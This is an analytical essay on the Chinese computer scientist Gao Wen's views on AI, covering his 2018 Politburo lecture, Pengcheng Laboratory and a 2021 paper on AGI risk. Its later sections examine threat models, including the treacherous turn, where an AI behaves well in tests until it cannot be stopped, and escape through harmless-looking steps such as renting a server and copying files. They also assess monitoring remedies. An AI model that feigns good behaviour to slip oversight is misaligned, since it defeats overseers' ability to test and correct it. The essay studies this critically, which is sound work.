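# Gao Wen's views on AI capability, computing power and risk since his 2018 Politburo lecture

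## Who is Gao Wen, and how should his statements be read?

Gao Wen (高文, born in 1956; Wen Gao on his English-language papers) is a Chinese computer scientist. He is a professor at Peking University and directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen. His specialty is video coding, which means compressing video into fewer bits. On 31 October 2018 he lectured on artificial intelligence to the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Chinese Communist Party.

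Very few AI researchers in any country have had an audience like the Politburo, so Gao's opinions on advanced AI are worth finding out. It is hard to tell whether he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks, and whether the prospect worries him. This is partly because he usually speaks for a laboratory or a national plan as well as for himself.

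### Career

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises Gao's early career in its annotations to a 2018 list of AI advisers to China's Ministry of Education. Gao took his first degree in Harbin in 1982 and a doctorate in computer applications at the Harbin Institute of Technology in 1988. He earned a second doctorate, in electronics, at the University of Tokyo in 1991, and spent part of 1993 as a visiting scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. From 1996 to 2000 he headed the expert group on intelligent computing in the 863 Program, a state programme for high-technology research, so he was helping the state decide which computing research to back about twenty years before the Politburo lecture.

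In 2002 he set up the Audio Video Coding Standard workgroup (AVS), which writes China's own standards for compressing video and sound. At the time he also led the Chinese delegation to MPEG, the international body that sets such standards. This history is relevant to his arguments for home-grown technology, because he was building a Chinese alternative to a foreign standard long before the disputes over AI chips. He joined Peking University in 2006, and his video-coding work later won a first-class national invention award. He is also a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which gives him the title "academician" and a good deal of standing with officials.

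From 2013 to 2018 Gao was a deputy head of the National Natural Science Foundation, a main state funder of basic research in China. He has both sought research funding and helped run an agency that awards it.

Gao took up three posts in 2018. He joined the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which was formed that year to help carry out the 2017 national AI plan. The Ministry of Education made him deputy chief of its own AI advisory group, whose members included university presidents and executives from Baidu, Tencent and Microsoft Research Asia. He also became the founding director of Pengcheng Laboratory while remaining at Peking University, whose staff page, *GAO Wen*, lists both the directorship and a Boya Chair professorship.

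### Pengcheng Laboratory

The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up the laboratory (often written Peng Cheng, or PCL) in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a 2025 commentary by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. The laboratory's own staff stress its tie to Beijing in *Faculty Position*, a recruitment text from 2023 or shortly before. They tell applicants that the central authorities approved its founding, that it carries out major national research projects, and that its research funds are "stable and ample". The two accounts are broadly compatible. Local governments founded the laboratory with central approval, and it does research that the central state wants done.

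The amount of money involved is unclear, because MERICS gives no budget and "ample" is the language of a job advertisement. The recruitment text does give some idea of the laboratory's scale. It lists 31 academicians among the full-time and joint appointments, 145,000 square metres of offices, and a planned new campus of 2,039 *mu* (about 136 hectares). The laboratory also trains its own recruits. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *2021年南方科技大学-鹏城实验室联合培养博士研究生专项计划招生简章* (2021), an admissions notice for a joint doctoral programme with a Shenzhen university, offered 30 places to students whose thesis work would form part of the laboratory's national tasks. The notice describes the laboratory as part of the country's "strategic scientific and technological force" in networks and information, an official label for institutions that exist to meet state goals.

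The laboratory's best-known possession is Pengcheng Cloudbrain, a series of AI computing clusters that is also its main link to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. MERICS reports that Cloudbrain helped Huawei and Baidu train large language models, and that by 2025 the laboratory was using it to run Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese-made chips. Gao's laboratory thus provides computing power for Chinese firms' models and a large, visible use for Chinese chips, which gives anyone in his position reasons to want the models and the chips to succeed.

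The United States put the laboratory on its Entity List on 6 January 2025. Exporters therefore need a licence to send Pengcheng any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and officials start from a presumption of refusal. The entry was still in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations, on 13 July 2026.

In *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security accused seven Chinese organisations as a group, including Gao's laboratory, of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of military modernisation. It also tied them to hypersonic weapons development and to software for modelling weapons damage. Two of the others are optics institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Bureau did not specify which of the seven had done what, so the notice is not evidence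 that Gao's laboratory in particular works on hypersonic weapons.

Pengcheng Laboratory runs one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, and MERICS writes that the Chinese military is believed to rehearse offensive operations on it. The man behind the range is Fang Binxing, best known for creating the Great Firewall, China's system of internet censorship. The claim about military use is an outside assessment, and MERICS reports it as a belief, not an established fact. But it shows why foreign governments don't treat the laboratory as an ordinary academic institute.

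Engineers abroad have been willing to honor Gao himself. In the same year as the listing, the IEEE, the international engineering society based in New York, gave him an award for his work on AI computing infrastructure and video encoding.

### Three Chinese terms

Most of what Gao has said about AI he said in Chinese, and three terms cause most of the trouble in translation.

强人工智能 (*qiang rengong zhineng*) literally means "strong artificial intelligence". Chinese writers use it for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in general. Some also require the AI to be conscious, which is closer to what the philosopher John Searle meant when he introduced "strong AI" in 1980, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) means "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and is the usual Chinese term for AGI. Its emphasis is on the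 range of tasks a system can do.

"General-purpose AI" and "strong AI" overlap, and many people use the terms interchangeably, but they can mean different things. A scientist who thinks strong AI requires consciousness could consistently expect general-purpose AI within ten years and strong AI never. If a translator writes "AGI" for both, that scientist will seem to have contradicted himself. This is a real risk with Gao, because a 2021 paper he co-signed on the dangers of such systems uses 强人工智能 in Chinese and "AGI" in English.

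The last of the three, 安全 (*anquan*), means both "safety" and "security". In discussions of AI, English speakers tend to use "safety" for unintended harm, including the possibility that people lose control of a system, and "security" for deliberate harm by an attacker or a hostile state.

The translation of a single word can change what a Chinese statement about AI risk seems to mean. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) is an English version of the state news agency Xinhua's summary of the meeting at which Gao lectured. In it, Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, calls for work on the potential risks of AI, for the protection of national security, and for steps to "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". The word translated as "secure" is 安全, which is also the second half of the Chinese term for "national security" a few characters earlier. If it is translated as "safe"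 instead, Xi seems to be worrying about accidents, perhaps even about machines escaping human control, rather than about guarding systems against China's enemies. Both translations are defensible.

Readers draw large conclusions from translation choices like this one. In December 2024, a group of Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge on AI 安全, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign thinking about catastrophic risk is very similar. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, disagreed, pointing to government standards for AI 安全 published in March 2025, which 10 of the 17 signatories had helped draft. The standards list 31 risks, starting with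 violations of "core socialist values".

Colville gives strong evidence of what regulators want from companies, but it doesn't settle what an individual scientist means by 安全, which can be translated as "security" or "safety". The only good guide to Gao's meaning is the examples he gives. He means security if he goes on to describe stolen data, and safety if he describes a system that resists correction.

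### Four kinds of evidence

Gao's views on AI have to be pieced together from a co-authored academic paper, signed essays in the party press, reports of his speeches and interviews, and the output of the laboratory he runs. Some of these sources are better evidence of his personal beliefs than others.

Gao co-authored the 2021 paper, so he presumably found its subject respectable and its argument defensible, but it is hard to infer much more. He has more than 1,100 technical articles to his name, too many to have written alone, and senior scientists routinely sign work that students and colleagues have drafted. A striking sentence in a joint paper may be Gao's considered view, or a co-author's view that he saw no reason to remove. It is more likely to be Gao's view if he has made the same point elsewhere on his own.

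A signed essay in a party newspaper has one name on it, which removes most of the doubt about authorship, though an assistant may have written the draft. But party newspapers print experts' essays to explain and support policy, and contributors know this. Such an essay is very good evidence of what Gao is willing to urge on officials in public, but poor evidence of his doubts and worse evidence of his views on subjects he leaves out. If he doesn't mention AGI, he may think it is remote, or he may have been writing about something else.

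Gao is more likely to offer a forecast or an aside in speeches and interviews. But a reporter has usually chosen what to keep, and may have cut an hour's talk to four sentences. A transcript that includes the question is much better evidence of his views than a paraphrase, and a claim he makes in several talks is better evidence than one he makes once. Xinhua's summary of the Politburo session is among the weakest evidence of this kind. Its only sentence on Gao reports that he explained the subject and offered his opinions and suggestions. The rest is Xi's speech, and none of it can safely be treated as Gao's opinion.

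The laboratory's large spending on computing clusters and models, and its plans for more clusters, show what Gao and his funders together think is worth paying for. They don't establish that he expects AI to become enormously capable, because the laboratory takes on national tasks and its director would build the clusters whether he thought AGI was five years away or a confused idea.

### What he has to gain

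Gao's interests are public. China Daily's *Gao Wen* (2023), a short biography for a forum, lists him as a deputy to the National People's Congress (China's legislature), chairman of AITISA, a national alliance of AI companies and research institutes, and leader of AVS. His laboratory also needs large computing budgets every year and has to plan around American export controls. One would expect someone in these posts to say that computing power is a national priority, that China needs its own chips and standards, and that the state should pay for them.

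None of this makes him insincere. Somebody who honestly believed that computing power would decide the future of AI might well choose to run exactly this kind of laboratory. The problem is one of evidence: if Gao would have said a thing whether or not he believed it, then his saying it tells us little about his beliefs. His calls for more computing power fall mostly under that heading. A remark that cuts against the laboratory's interests would tell us more, for instance that bigger models will not lead to general intelligence, or that there are systems nobody should build. MERICS mentions a mild case. Gao wants to redesign "city brain" systems, which use AI to manage urban services, so that they need *less* computing power. (It is only a mild case because the redesign is his own research programme.)

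It isn't obvious how Gao's incentives would affect what he says about AGI. Predicting its arrival could help to justify the next computing cluster, but warning of its dangers could bring unwelcome controls on that cluster. A senior adviser who speculates too freely about either may also look unserious to officials who want AI in factories and hospitals. A clear statement from Gao about AGI, in either direction, is therefore harder to dismiss as budget-seeking than another appeal for computing power.

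## What did he tell the Politburo in October 2018?

Nobody appears to have published a text, slides or a recording of Gao's lecture to the Politburo on 31 October 2018. Nearly every senior Chinese AI scientist was saying at the time that the country was strong in data and applications and weak in basic theory and chips, so he probably told China's leaders the same. Whether he said anything about general AI is unknown.

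### How a study session works

Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, began the Politburo's collective study sessions in December 2002, and the Politburo had held 144 by October 2020. At most sessions, the leaders hear a lecture from an invited expert, discuss it, and listen to closing remarks from the general secretary. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) reconstructs this procedure from Chinese press reports and lecturers' recollections.

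A Politburo member can propose a lecture topic from the policy area he or she oversees, and a party body such as the Central Committee's General Office can suggest one of current importance. The general secretary presumably makes the final decision. The party's Central Policy Research Office then looks for a lecturer, with help from the ministries and institutes that know the field. Gore, of the National University of Singapore, presumes that this office also vets the lecturer and the content of the lecture.

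Preparing a Politburo lecture takes months. Qin Yaqing, a university vice president who lectured on world politics in February 2004, took four months and several mock seminars to prepare a 45-minute talk. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 prepared for more than three months, according to an anonymous 2025 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. There can be up to three dress rehearsals. If Gao took about as long, he would have started around July 2018.

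A session lasts about two hours and normally takes place in Huairen Hall, inside the leadership compound in Beijing. The lecturer sits at one end of a large oval table, facing the general secretary at the other. The lecture takes about 80 minutes, questions and discussion about 30, and the general secretary's remarks about 10. The lecturer is supposed to cover the main theories, controversies and recent developments in the field, and to recommend policies.

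Some lecturers do seem to have had an effect. Zhang Li, who ran a research centre at the education ministry, lectured on schooling in August 2006 and set off a heated discussion of rural poverty. The government later raised subsidies for poor rural students, and Zhang believed that the lecture had helped. (The officials who chose the topic may of course have had subsidies in mind already.)

That was under Hu. Xi has cut the number of lecturers per session from two to one and invited many more officials and business executives. All 88 lecturers in Hu's first term were scholars, whereas 35 of those in Xi's first term were not. Gore thinks the sessions are becoming less about real learning and more a way of signalling policy, or even a "political charade". ChinaTalk's contributor also writes that party officials pick an expert and rework the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities.

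Gao was an academic at a time when the Politburo was inviting fewer academics to lecture, and he seems to have been the only speaker. But party officials had probably reviewed his lecture well before he gave it.

### The official summary

Xi first gathered the Politburo to study AI in October 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Develop and control*. The session's formal subject was the current state of AI and trends in its development.

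Xinhua's single sentence on Gao's "opinions and suggestions" is a stock formula, so we can't tell from it whether his suggestions were bold or routine. CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), shows that Xinhua used almost the same words for Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who gave the Politburo its next AI lecture in April 2025. The English-language state newspaper China Daily left out Gao and everything Xi said about risk in *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018).

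In DigiChina's translation of the Chinese summary, Xi began his list of tasks with basic theory. He said scientists should enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of the field and make disruptive breakthroughs in theories, methods, tools and systems, so that China would be in the front rank of AI research. On core technology, he wanted China to look hard at its weak points and make sure it controlled the most important AI technologies itself. Zhang Lifan, a commentator in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that this reflected Xi's belief in self-reliance.

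Applications got the most space. Xi said that China should exploit its huge quantities of data and huge market, and let demand guide research. He wanted AI used in factories, farms, services, schools, hospitals, care for the elderly and government decision-making, and "in depth" in policing and public security.

He said much less about risk. Besides calling for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable", he asked for research on legal, ethical and social questions, and for laws and ethical rules based on that research. He gave no example of a danger, so it is unclear whether he meant accidents or attacks. The summary contains nothing about general or strong AI.

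Officials could have written much of Xi's ten-minute closing speech before Gao's lecture, since it borrows whole lists from a document published fifteen months earlier. The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the national AI plan, attributes recent progress to the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science. Xi named the same five things in the same order. He then repeated almost word for word the plan's list of AI's "new characteristics", such as deep learning and human-machine cooperation.

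The summary establishes that Gao lectured, what his subject was, that he made recommendations, and that the members discussed it. It is reasonable to infer that he spoke for about 80 minutes, that party officials had approved what he said, and that he kept close to the 2017 plan, since he was one of its official advisers. His recommendations are unknown, as is anything he said about risk.

The text of Gao's lecture may never be published. Xinhua doesn't report the discussions, and Gore mentions only the general secretary's speeches as later appearing in full. Even those can take years. Xi's remarks at a November 2015 session on Marxist economics came out in August 2020.

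### A lecture given five days earlier

The full text of another scientist's lecture from the same week is available in English. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which does the legislature's work between its annual meetings. CCAS's *China-Internal*, a note from an Indian research centre, dates the session to 26 October 2018. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, spoke at length about general AI, which the summary of Gao's session does not mention.

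Tan divided AI into specialised systems, which do one well-defined task, and general systems, which can see, reason, learn and plan across many tasks as a human brain does. Specialised systems had already beaten people at Go and at some kinds of image recognition. He said general AI was "still in its starting phase" and had a long way to go, mainly because existing systems were good at perceiving and learning but very weak at abstraction and reasoning. He said they had intelligence without wisdom and IQ without EQ. He described general AI as "also known as strong AI", so he at least treated the two Chinese terms as synonyms.

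Tan described human-level intelligence in machines as the field's "grand ultimate goal", and the move from specialised to general AI as an inevitable trend. He pointed out that DeepMind was aiming for general AI, and that Microsoft had opened a laboratory for it with more than a hundred scientists. But he thought that general intelligence in real environments would take medium- and long-term work. He listed several popular beliefs as errors, including that general AI would come very soon and that robots would rule the world within 30 years. He worried that unrealistic goals, which had caused earlier collapses in AI research, could cause another.

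Tan was encouraging about China's market, data and range of possible uses for AI, but blunt about its weaknesses in research, talent, chips and basic software. By his team's count, China had 248 high-quality papers on frontier AI topics, against 1,325 for the United States. He cited a LinkedIn estimate of a little over 50,000 AI professionals in China and more than 850,000 in America. No Chinese company appeared in the top ten of a ranking of AI chip firms. He cited the recent American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, as proof that China needed its own chips and basic software. He also thought AI in China risked becoming a bubble, with local governments and investors rushing into the field without understanding it.

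Tan's lecture seems a reasonable stand-in for Gao's. The two men had similar standing, and each addressed very senior officials in the same week. Tan's main themes also appear in Xi's speech, including basic research, home-grown core technology, and the need for trained people and better laws. Tan called for AI that was "secure, controllable, and reliable", and Xi used the same three adjectives in a different order. This overlap suggests that a lecture like Tan's would have suited the Politburo session well.

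Tan's text is much weaker evidence of what Gao said about general AI. It shows that a senior scientist could raise the subject in front of China's leaders that week, define it, and call it distant. Gao could have said the same, skipped the subject, or been more optimistic, and Xinhua's summary would fit any of these.

### Gao's own lists

Gao's public talks are a better guide to his own opinions. In May 2019, seven months after the Politburo session, he gave a keynote at a big-data trade fair in Guiyang, in south-west China. According to DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* (2019), he listed four advantages and four shortcomings of Chinese AI. The advantages were strong policy support, plenty of data, many uses for AI, and many promising young people. The shortcomings were in basic research and original algorithms, core components, open-source platforms (shared software that anyone can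 use and modify), and top talent.

The table sets his list beside Tan's lecture and Xi's speech.

| Theme | Tan, 26 October 2018 | Xi, 31 October 2018 | Gao, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Strength | Strength | Strength |
| Market or range of uses | Strength | Strength | Strength |
| Basic research | Weakness | Priority | Weakness |
| Chips and other core technology | Weakness | Priority | Weakness |
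| Top talent | Weakness | Priority | Weakness |
| Open-source platforms | Weakness | Absent | Weakness |
| General AI | Distant goal | Absent | Absent |

The close match between Gao and Xi does not show that the Guiyang speech repeated the Politburo lecture. As DigiChina points out, all the shortcomings Gao listed were already in the 2017 plan. His colleagues commonly cited them too. Zhao (2018), in *顶级专家谈中国AI“差在哪儿”*, reported on a panel about China's weaknesses at a 2018 AI industry meeting in Suzhou. Wang Haifeng, a senior vice president of Baidu, told the panel that Europeans and especially Americans had come up with most of the theories and algorithms in use, and that the lack of home-grown chips was increasingly holding China back. Han Liqun, who helped lead a national robotics alliance, thought the foundations would take ten or twenty years of slow work.

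This makes it more likely that Gao described the same weaknesses to the Politburo, because almost any expert would have. It also means we can't conclude from Xi's remarks about them that he learned of them from Gao.

DigiChina took the Guiyang speech as a sign that China had made little progress on its weaknesses since 2017. That may be true, but the speech is poor evidence for it, because Gao, a member of an official advisory committee, was repeating the official list of problems and may not have measured progress himself.

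Gao was more specific that autumn, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the city. It opened on 31 October 2019, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), exactly a year after the Politburo session. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), which draws on an anonymous attendee's notes, describes his slides. According to the slides, two American firms, Xilinx and Altera, had nearly 90% of the market for FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Nvidia had nearly 70% of the world market for graphics processors, the chips most used to train AI. Gao also cited Boston Dynamics' walking robot, Atlas, which depended on the company's big lead in precise sensors and movement-control algorithms.

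He also worried about software. His laboratory was building a site where Chinese programmers could store and share code, largely in case the United States cut off access to GitHub, the American site most of them used. The attendee doubted it would work, because programmers go where their collaborators already are.

Here Gao filled in the one item in his Guiyang list that Xi's speech does not mention. If he recommended anything to the Politburo beyond the standard themes, it was plausibly open-source software, but this is only a guess. Gao gave both talks after the lecture, when any official scientist would have been expected to repeat what Xi had said there.

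### Who influenced whom?

In his speech, Xi compared AI to the 头雁 (*touyan*), the "head goose" at the front of a flying flock (DigiChina translates it as "lead goose"). He meant that progress in AI pulls other technologies and industries along. The same image appears later in Gao's writing, so Xi might have picked it up from the lecture.

Gao's later use of the phrase doesn't support that theory. In a 2025 essay for People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, he puts it in quotation marks and credits it to Xi. He also repeats, without quotation marks, Xi's 2018 description of AI as a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The essay's subtitle presents it as a guide to understanding what Xi has said about AI, and party officials at one university used it that way. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly political reading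 list for staff and students, has Xi's remarks at the April 2025 study session as compulsory reading and Gao's essay as optional.

The idea behind Xi's image of AI as a lead goose predates the lecture. In December 2017 China's industry ministry wrote of AI's "spillover effect" and how it would pull other technologies forward, in *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (MIIT, 2017). Xi's sentence uses the same Chinese words for spilling over and pulling along, and adds the image of the goose. The image spread quickly after the session. By late November another academician, Li Guojie, was due to explain in a public lecture why AI was the lead goose of the digital economy, according to Tencent Cloud's *中国工程院院士李国杰带你理性地认识人工智能* (2018).

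Somebody added the goose between December 2017 and October 2018, or borrowed it from a source that nobody has traced. Gao and a speechwriter are equally plausible candidates. Finding that Gao used the image before 31 October 2018 would be good evidence that he was responsible, but no such use has been found.

The question may not have a clear answer. If officials spent months reviewing Gao's drafts while they or their colleagues prepared Xi's remarks, each text could have borrowed phrases from the other before the lecture. Gao had the best chance of changing somebody's mind during the half-hour of discussion. After Qin Yaqing's lecture in 2004, Hu Jintao asked the first question, about financial security, and later discussed the subject with Qin privately. If Xi and Gao had a similar conversation, there would be no public record of it.

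ChinaTalk's contributor sees influence in the choice of lecturer. Both experts who have briefed the Politburo on AI have spoken about its risks, and the article suggests that Xi's chosen experts are closer to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, deep learning pioneers who warn about advanced AI, than to Yann LeCun, a fellow pioneer who doubts such warnings. For Gao, the article cites the paper on the dangers of AGI that he co-signed. But that paper dates from 2021, so it can't be why he was chosen in 2018.

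## What does the 2021 paper he co-signed say about the dangers of AGI?

In June 2021 Gao and six colleagues at Peking University published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), a seven-page paper on how people might lose control of AGI. They concluded that an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in capability once an AI system can improve its own design, would by default be a catastrophe. The paper also defines AGI, discusses where its dangers would come from and how to judge them, and reviews possible defences. Gao's name comes last, the usual place for the senior scientist.

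*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI security and appeared in the Academy's journal, *Strategic Study of CAE*. The journal received the paper on 7 April and a revised version on 25 April, so the reviewers probably asked for few changes.

The authors mostly review other people's arguments and report no experiments. They draw above all on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about why machines much cleverer than people might be hard to control, which they cite five times. Four of the paper's 23 references are works by Huang Tiejun, the sixth of its seven authors, who has long argued that the way to build AGI is to copy the brain. In 2015 Huang predicted that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them, according to *What do Chinese scientists think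 about risks from AI?*, a 2026 essay on Huang and two other researchers.

### What the authors mean by AGI

Liu and colleagues call range the fundamental difference between AGI and weak AI. Tan Tieniu drew a similar distinction between general and specialised systems in his 2018 lecture.

Besides range, they require AGI to have consciousness, values and a view of the world, and they say it may have something like an animal's instincts. In their account, it needn't resemble a person. It might share human morality, or reason in a way entirely its own and become a kind of "machine with a soul".

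A program that did every office job well but felt nothing would have the range of abilities that the paper treats as AGI's "fundamental difference", but it would not fit the rest of the paper's description. The paper does not say whether such a program would be safe.

They also claim that nobody can reach AGI just by improving the algorithms of weak AI. They give no argument for this and cite only a 2019 article from a Chinese philosophy-of-science journal. If weak AI means a collection of single-purpose systems, the claim is close to true by definition, since improving a chess program's algorithms won't make it a translator. They add in brackets that they mean improvement without "system updates", but they don't explain what counts as one. A big enough change to weak AI might count, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

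They favour building AGI by studying and imitating the brain. They write that researchers generally expect to become able, gradually and within 20 years, to analyse animal and human brains in much finer detail, and could then use the results to design future neural networks. A "neurocomputer" built this way, which would pass signals as spikes like those of nerve cells, could be the physical platform for AGI. For this they cite a 2019 survey by Huang and Yu Zhaofei, another of the seven authors. Others in China also took the idea seriously at the time. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, describe a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs in AI by modelling human cognition.

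The 20 years apply to brain research, and the authors give no date for AGI itself. They report four Chinese scientists' opinions. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University thought that existing methods were flawed and real AI was still far off. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected several decades of work on problems that were basically mathematical. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that mainstream academics weren't aiming for AGI and shouldn't actively pursue it. Huang replied that humanity couldn't stop at weak AI, because nothing would halt the evolution of intelligence. The authors don't endorse any of these views, even though Huang is one of them.

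Nobody on this list thought AGI was close, but the Chinese text calls AGI a machine that people want "and are creating". The English translation mentions only a human desire to develop it.

### Three sources of danger

The first danger the paper describes is that nobody can explain what a model is doing. If a neurocomputer diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate its reliability from statistics, but they can't fully trust it without knowing which facts about the patient it relied on. Attackers could also exploit this ignorance. People already fool image-recognition networks by calculating which small changes to a picture will make the network misread it, and the paper points out that nobody knows whether some pattern of noise could do the same to a neurocomputer.

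They also worry about unreliable algorithms and hardware. A European rocket once failed because a high-precision number had more digits than the hardware could hold. In the "flash crash" on Wall Street, a mistaken assumption caused shares to be badly mispriced, with losses of over a trillion dollars by their figure. They expect hackers to attack AGI once it is widely used. These concerns are sensible, but they apply to any important software. The rocket and the trading systems weren't intelligent in any interesting sense. Such failures are a special reason to worry about AGI only if people let it run much more of the world.

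The last source is what the authors call the uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness. Developers build an initial agent, choose the rules by which it will evolve, and can control it well enough. But an AGI could design its own rules of evolution, perhaps far more efficiently than people can, and each improved version would be better at producing the next. Repeating this would take it well beyond human understanding. The authors add that its ability to calculate has no theoretical limit, that it could gradually take over all sorts of human activities, and that courts wouldn't know whether to treat it as a conscious subject or as somebody's property.

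The argument depends very little on consciousness, since a program could improve its successors without feeling anything, and a conscious one might be content to obey. The danger comes from a system that can improve itself and has aims that nobody intended. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also criticizes the paper for using "consciousness" inconsistently. Sometimes the word seems to mean whatever lets people learn quickly from few examples, and elsewhere it is closer to a capacity for scheming. The argument is much better if "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识) means having a will of one's own.

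### Why good behaviour in tests proves little

Liu and colleagues propose to assess AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour. They call this a risk assessment system in their abstract, but they give no scale, threshold or test. Nobody could therefore use it to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to release, though it works better as a set of reasons for worry.

Gao and his co-authors describe AI capability with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which they found in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape where the harder a task is for computers, the higher the ground. Rising water covers the tasks computers can already do, and it covered arithmetic long ago. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because computers then replace people in AI research. The authors expect productivity and living standards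 to change drastically after that. They also warn that people couldn't always rely on algorithms designed by an AI, particularly as today's systems are already black boxes to their users.

The picture may make the critical point look too sudden. Designing AI involves many tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next, and AI needn't reach human level at all of them at once. People might hand over most of the work without noticing any one moment when they lost control of it.

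In its discussion of motivation, the paper refers to the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has been behaving well stops doing so. While an AI with its own aims is weak, it has good reason to cooperate, because people who distrust it can shut it down or retrain it. It may even behave better as it becomes more intelligent. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer needs to pretend. An AI could also turn without having pretended. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to please its sponsor. It does this by working well until it is able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain instead.

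The version in the 2021 paper omits the pretence, which is the alarming part. The paper says there is no need to worry about AI while it is weak and under control, but that once it is conscious and surpasses people in every ability, it becomes hard to tell whether it will keep obeying. The reassurance about weak AI is hard to reconcile with the paper's own warnings about hackers and crashing markets, since software far less capable than a person can do plenty of harm.

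Liu and colleagues do bring up the pretence when they discuss behaviour. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from his own and whose work he can't fully observe. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that Bostrom sees two such problems in AI. A sponsor has to get developers to do what he wants, which is an old problem, and the developers have to get the AI to do what they want, which is a new one. Liu and colleagues discuss only the developers' problem. They argue that because an AGI could devise its own strategies from what it knows, people couldn't infer from its behaviour in early tests that it would be reliable later.

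They skip a step here that Bostrom's book supplies. An AGI that shared its developers' aims would behave well in a test, but so would one that didn't share them and wanted to be let out. Testers who see an AGI behave well therefore learn almost nothing about which kind it is.

This is the best argument in the paper, and it doesn't depend on consciousness or brain-like hardware. It requires a system that understands its situation well enough to know what the testers hope to see, so it barely applies to a simple image classifier. It shows that passing a test is poor evidence that AGI won't betray anyone, but it doesn't show that AGI will.

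The writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the reading-group guide, thinks the whole problem is ordinary engineering. If people dislike an AI's decisions, they will reprogram it, and he finds it highly improbable that engineers would build one that nobody could alter. This fairly answers the idea that machines will suddenly lock people out for no reason. It is less convincing against a treacherous turn, in which people see no need to correct the AI until they no longer can. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, a later essay on controlling what AI systems want, treats this as the fundamental difficulty: developers must make sure that an AI rejects catastrophic options, but they can't safely test it with a real one.

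### Remedies for the research stage

Liu and colleagues want researchers to base AGI on cognitive neuroscience, to look for a mathematical explanation of deep learning, and to build AGI on meta-learning, or "learning to learn". A meta-learning system uses its experience of past tasks to learn new ones faster. They think meta-learning would make models easier to interpret because it imitates how people learn.

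*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* casts doubt on this, since a general mechanism for learning could well be more abstract than a set of narrow ones, and so harder to understand. A worse problem is that, in the Chinese text, the authors hope meta-learning will help AGI "produce autonomous consciousness" as people do, apparently without noticing that they have just named autonomous consciousness (自主意识) as a source of danger.

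They say in their conclusion that AGI should serve people only passively and should not learn on its own initiative, which seems to contradict what they say about learning to learn. The Chinese sentence begins by mentioning privacy, so they may mean only that AGI shouldn't go looking for people's private information, which would be consistent with learning to learn. But a system that can work out what information a new task requires will often need information about people, and the authors don't explain how it would recognise where to stop.

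They think a complex AI's code is too opaque for anyone to constrain its values in the code itself. They imagine two connected networks, one representing values and one choosing actions. They concede that limiting the value network's reasoning would be extremely difficult, and propose putting explicit rules on the action network so that every action conforms to the correct values. They call this strict control of AGI's underlying values, but it controls only what AGI does. It can also miss a harmful plan made up of harmless steps. For example, renting a server and copying a file are both normal things for a program to do, and a program escaping its owners might do both.

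Gao and his co-authors would also monitor AGI from outside. "Trusted computing", which they compare to an immune system, checks whether a computer behaves as people expect. Applied to AGI, it would track the sequence of actions and interrupt any that went against the approved values. Tracking sequences partly answers the worry about steps that are harmless on their own. Monitoring also fits their distrust of early tests, because it checks what the system does in use and doesn't depend on predicting it. But it is hard to say what people should expect from a system that keeps redesigning itself.

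The fourth proposal is technical standards for model design, training methods, datasets and security. The authors justify the first two mainly by efficiency, since common components and interfaces would let chip makers speed up training. Those two standards would probably bring AGI closer without making it any safer. For datasets, the authors mention both security and quality. They call security standards the strongest assurance against risk, but say almost nothing about what those standards would contain.

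### Remedies for the application stage

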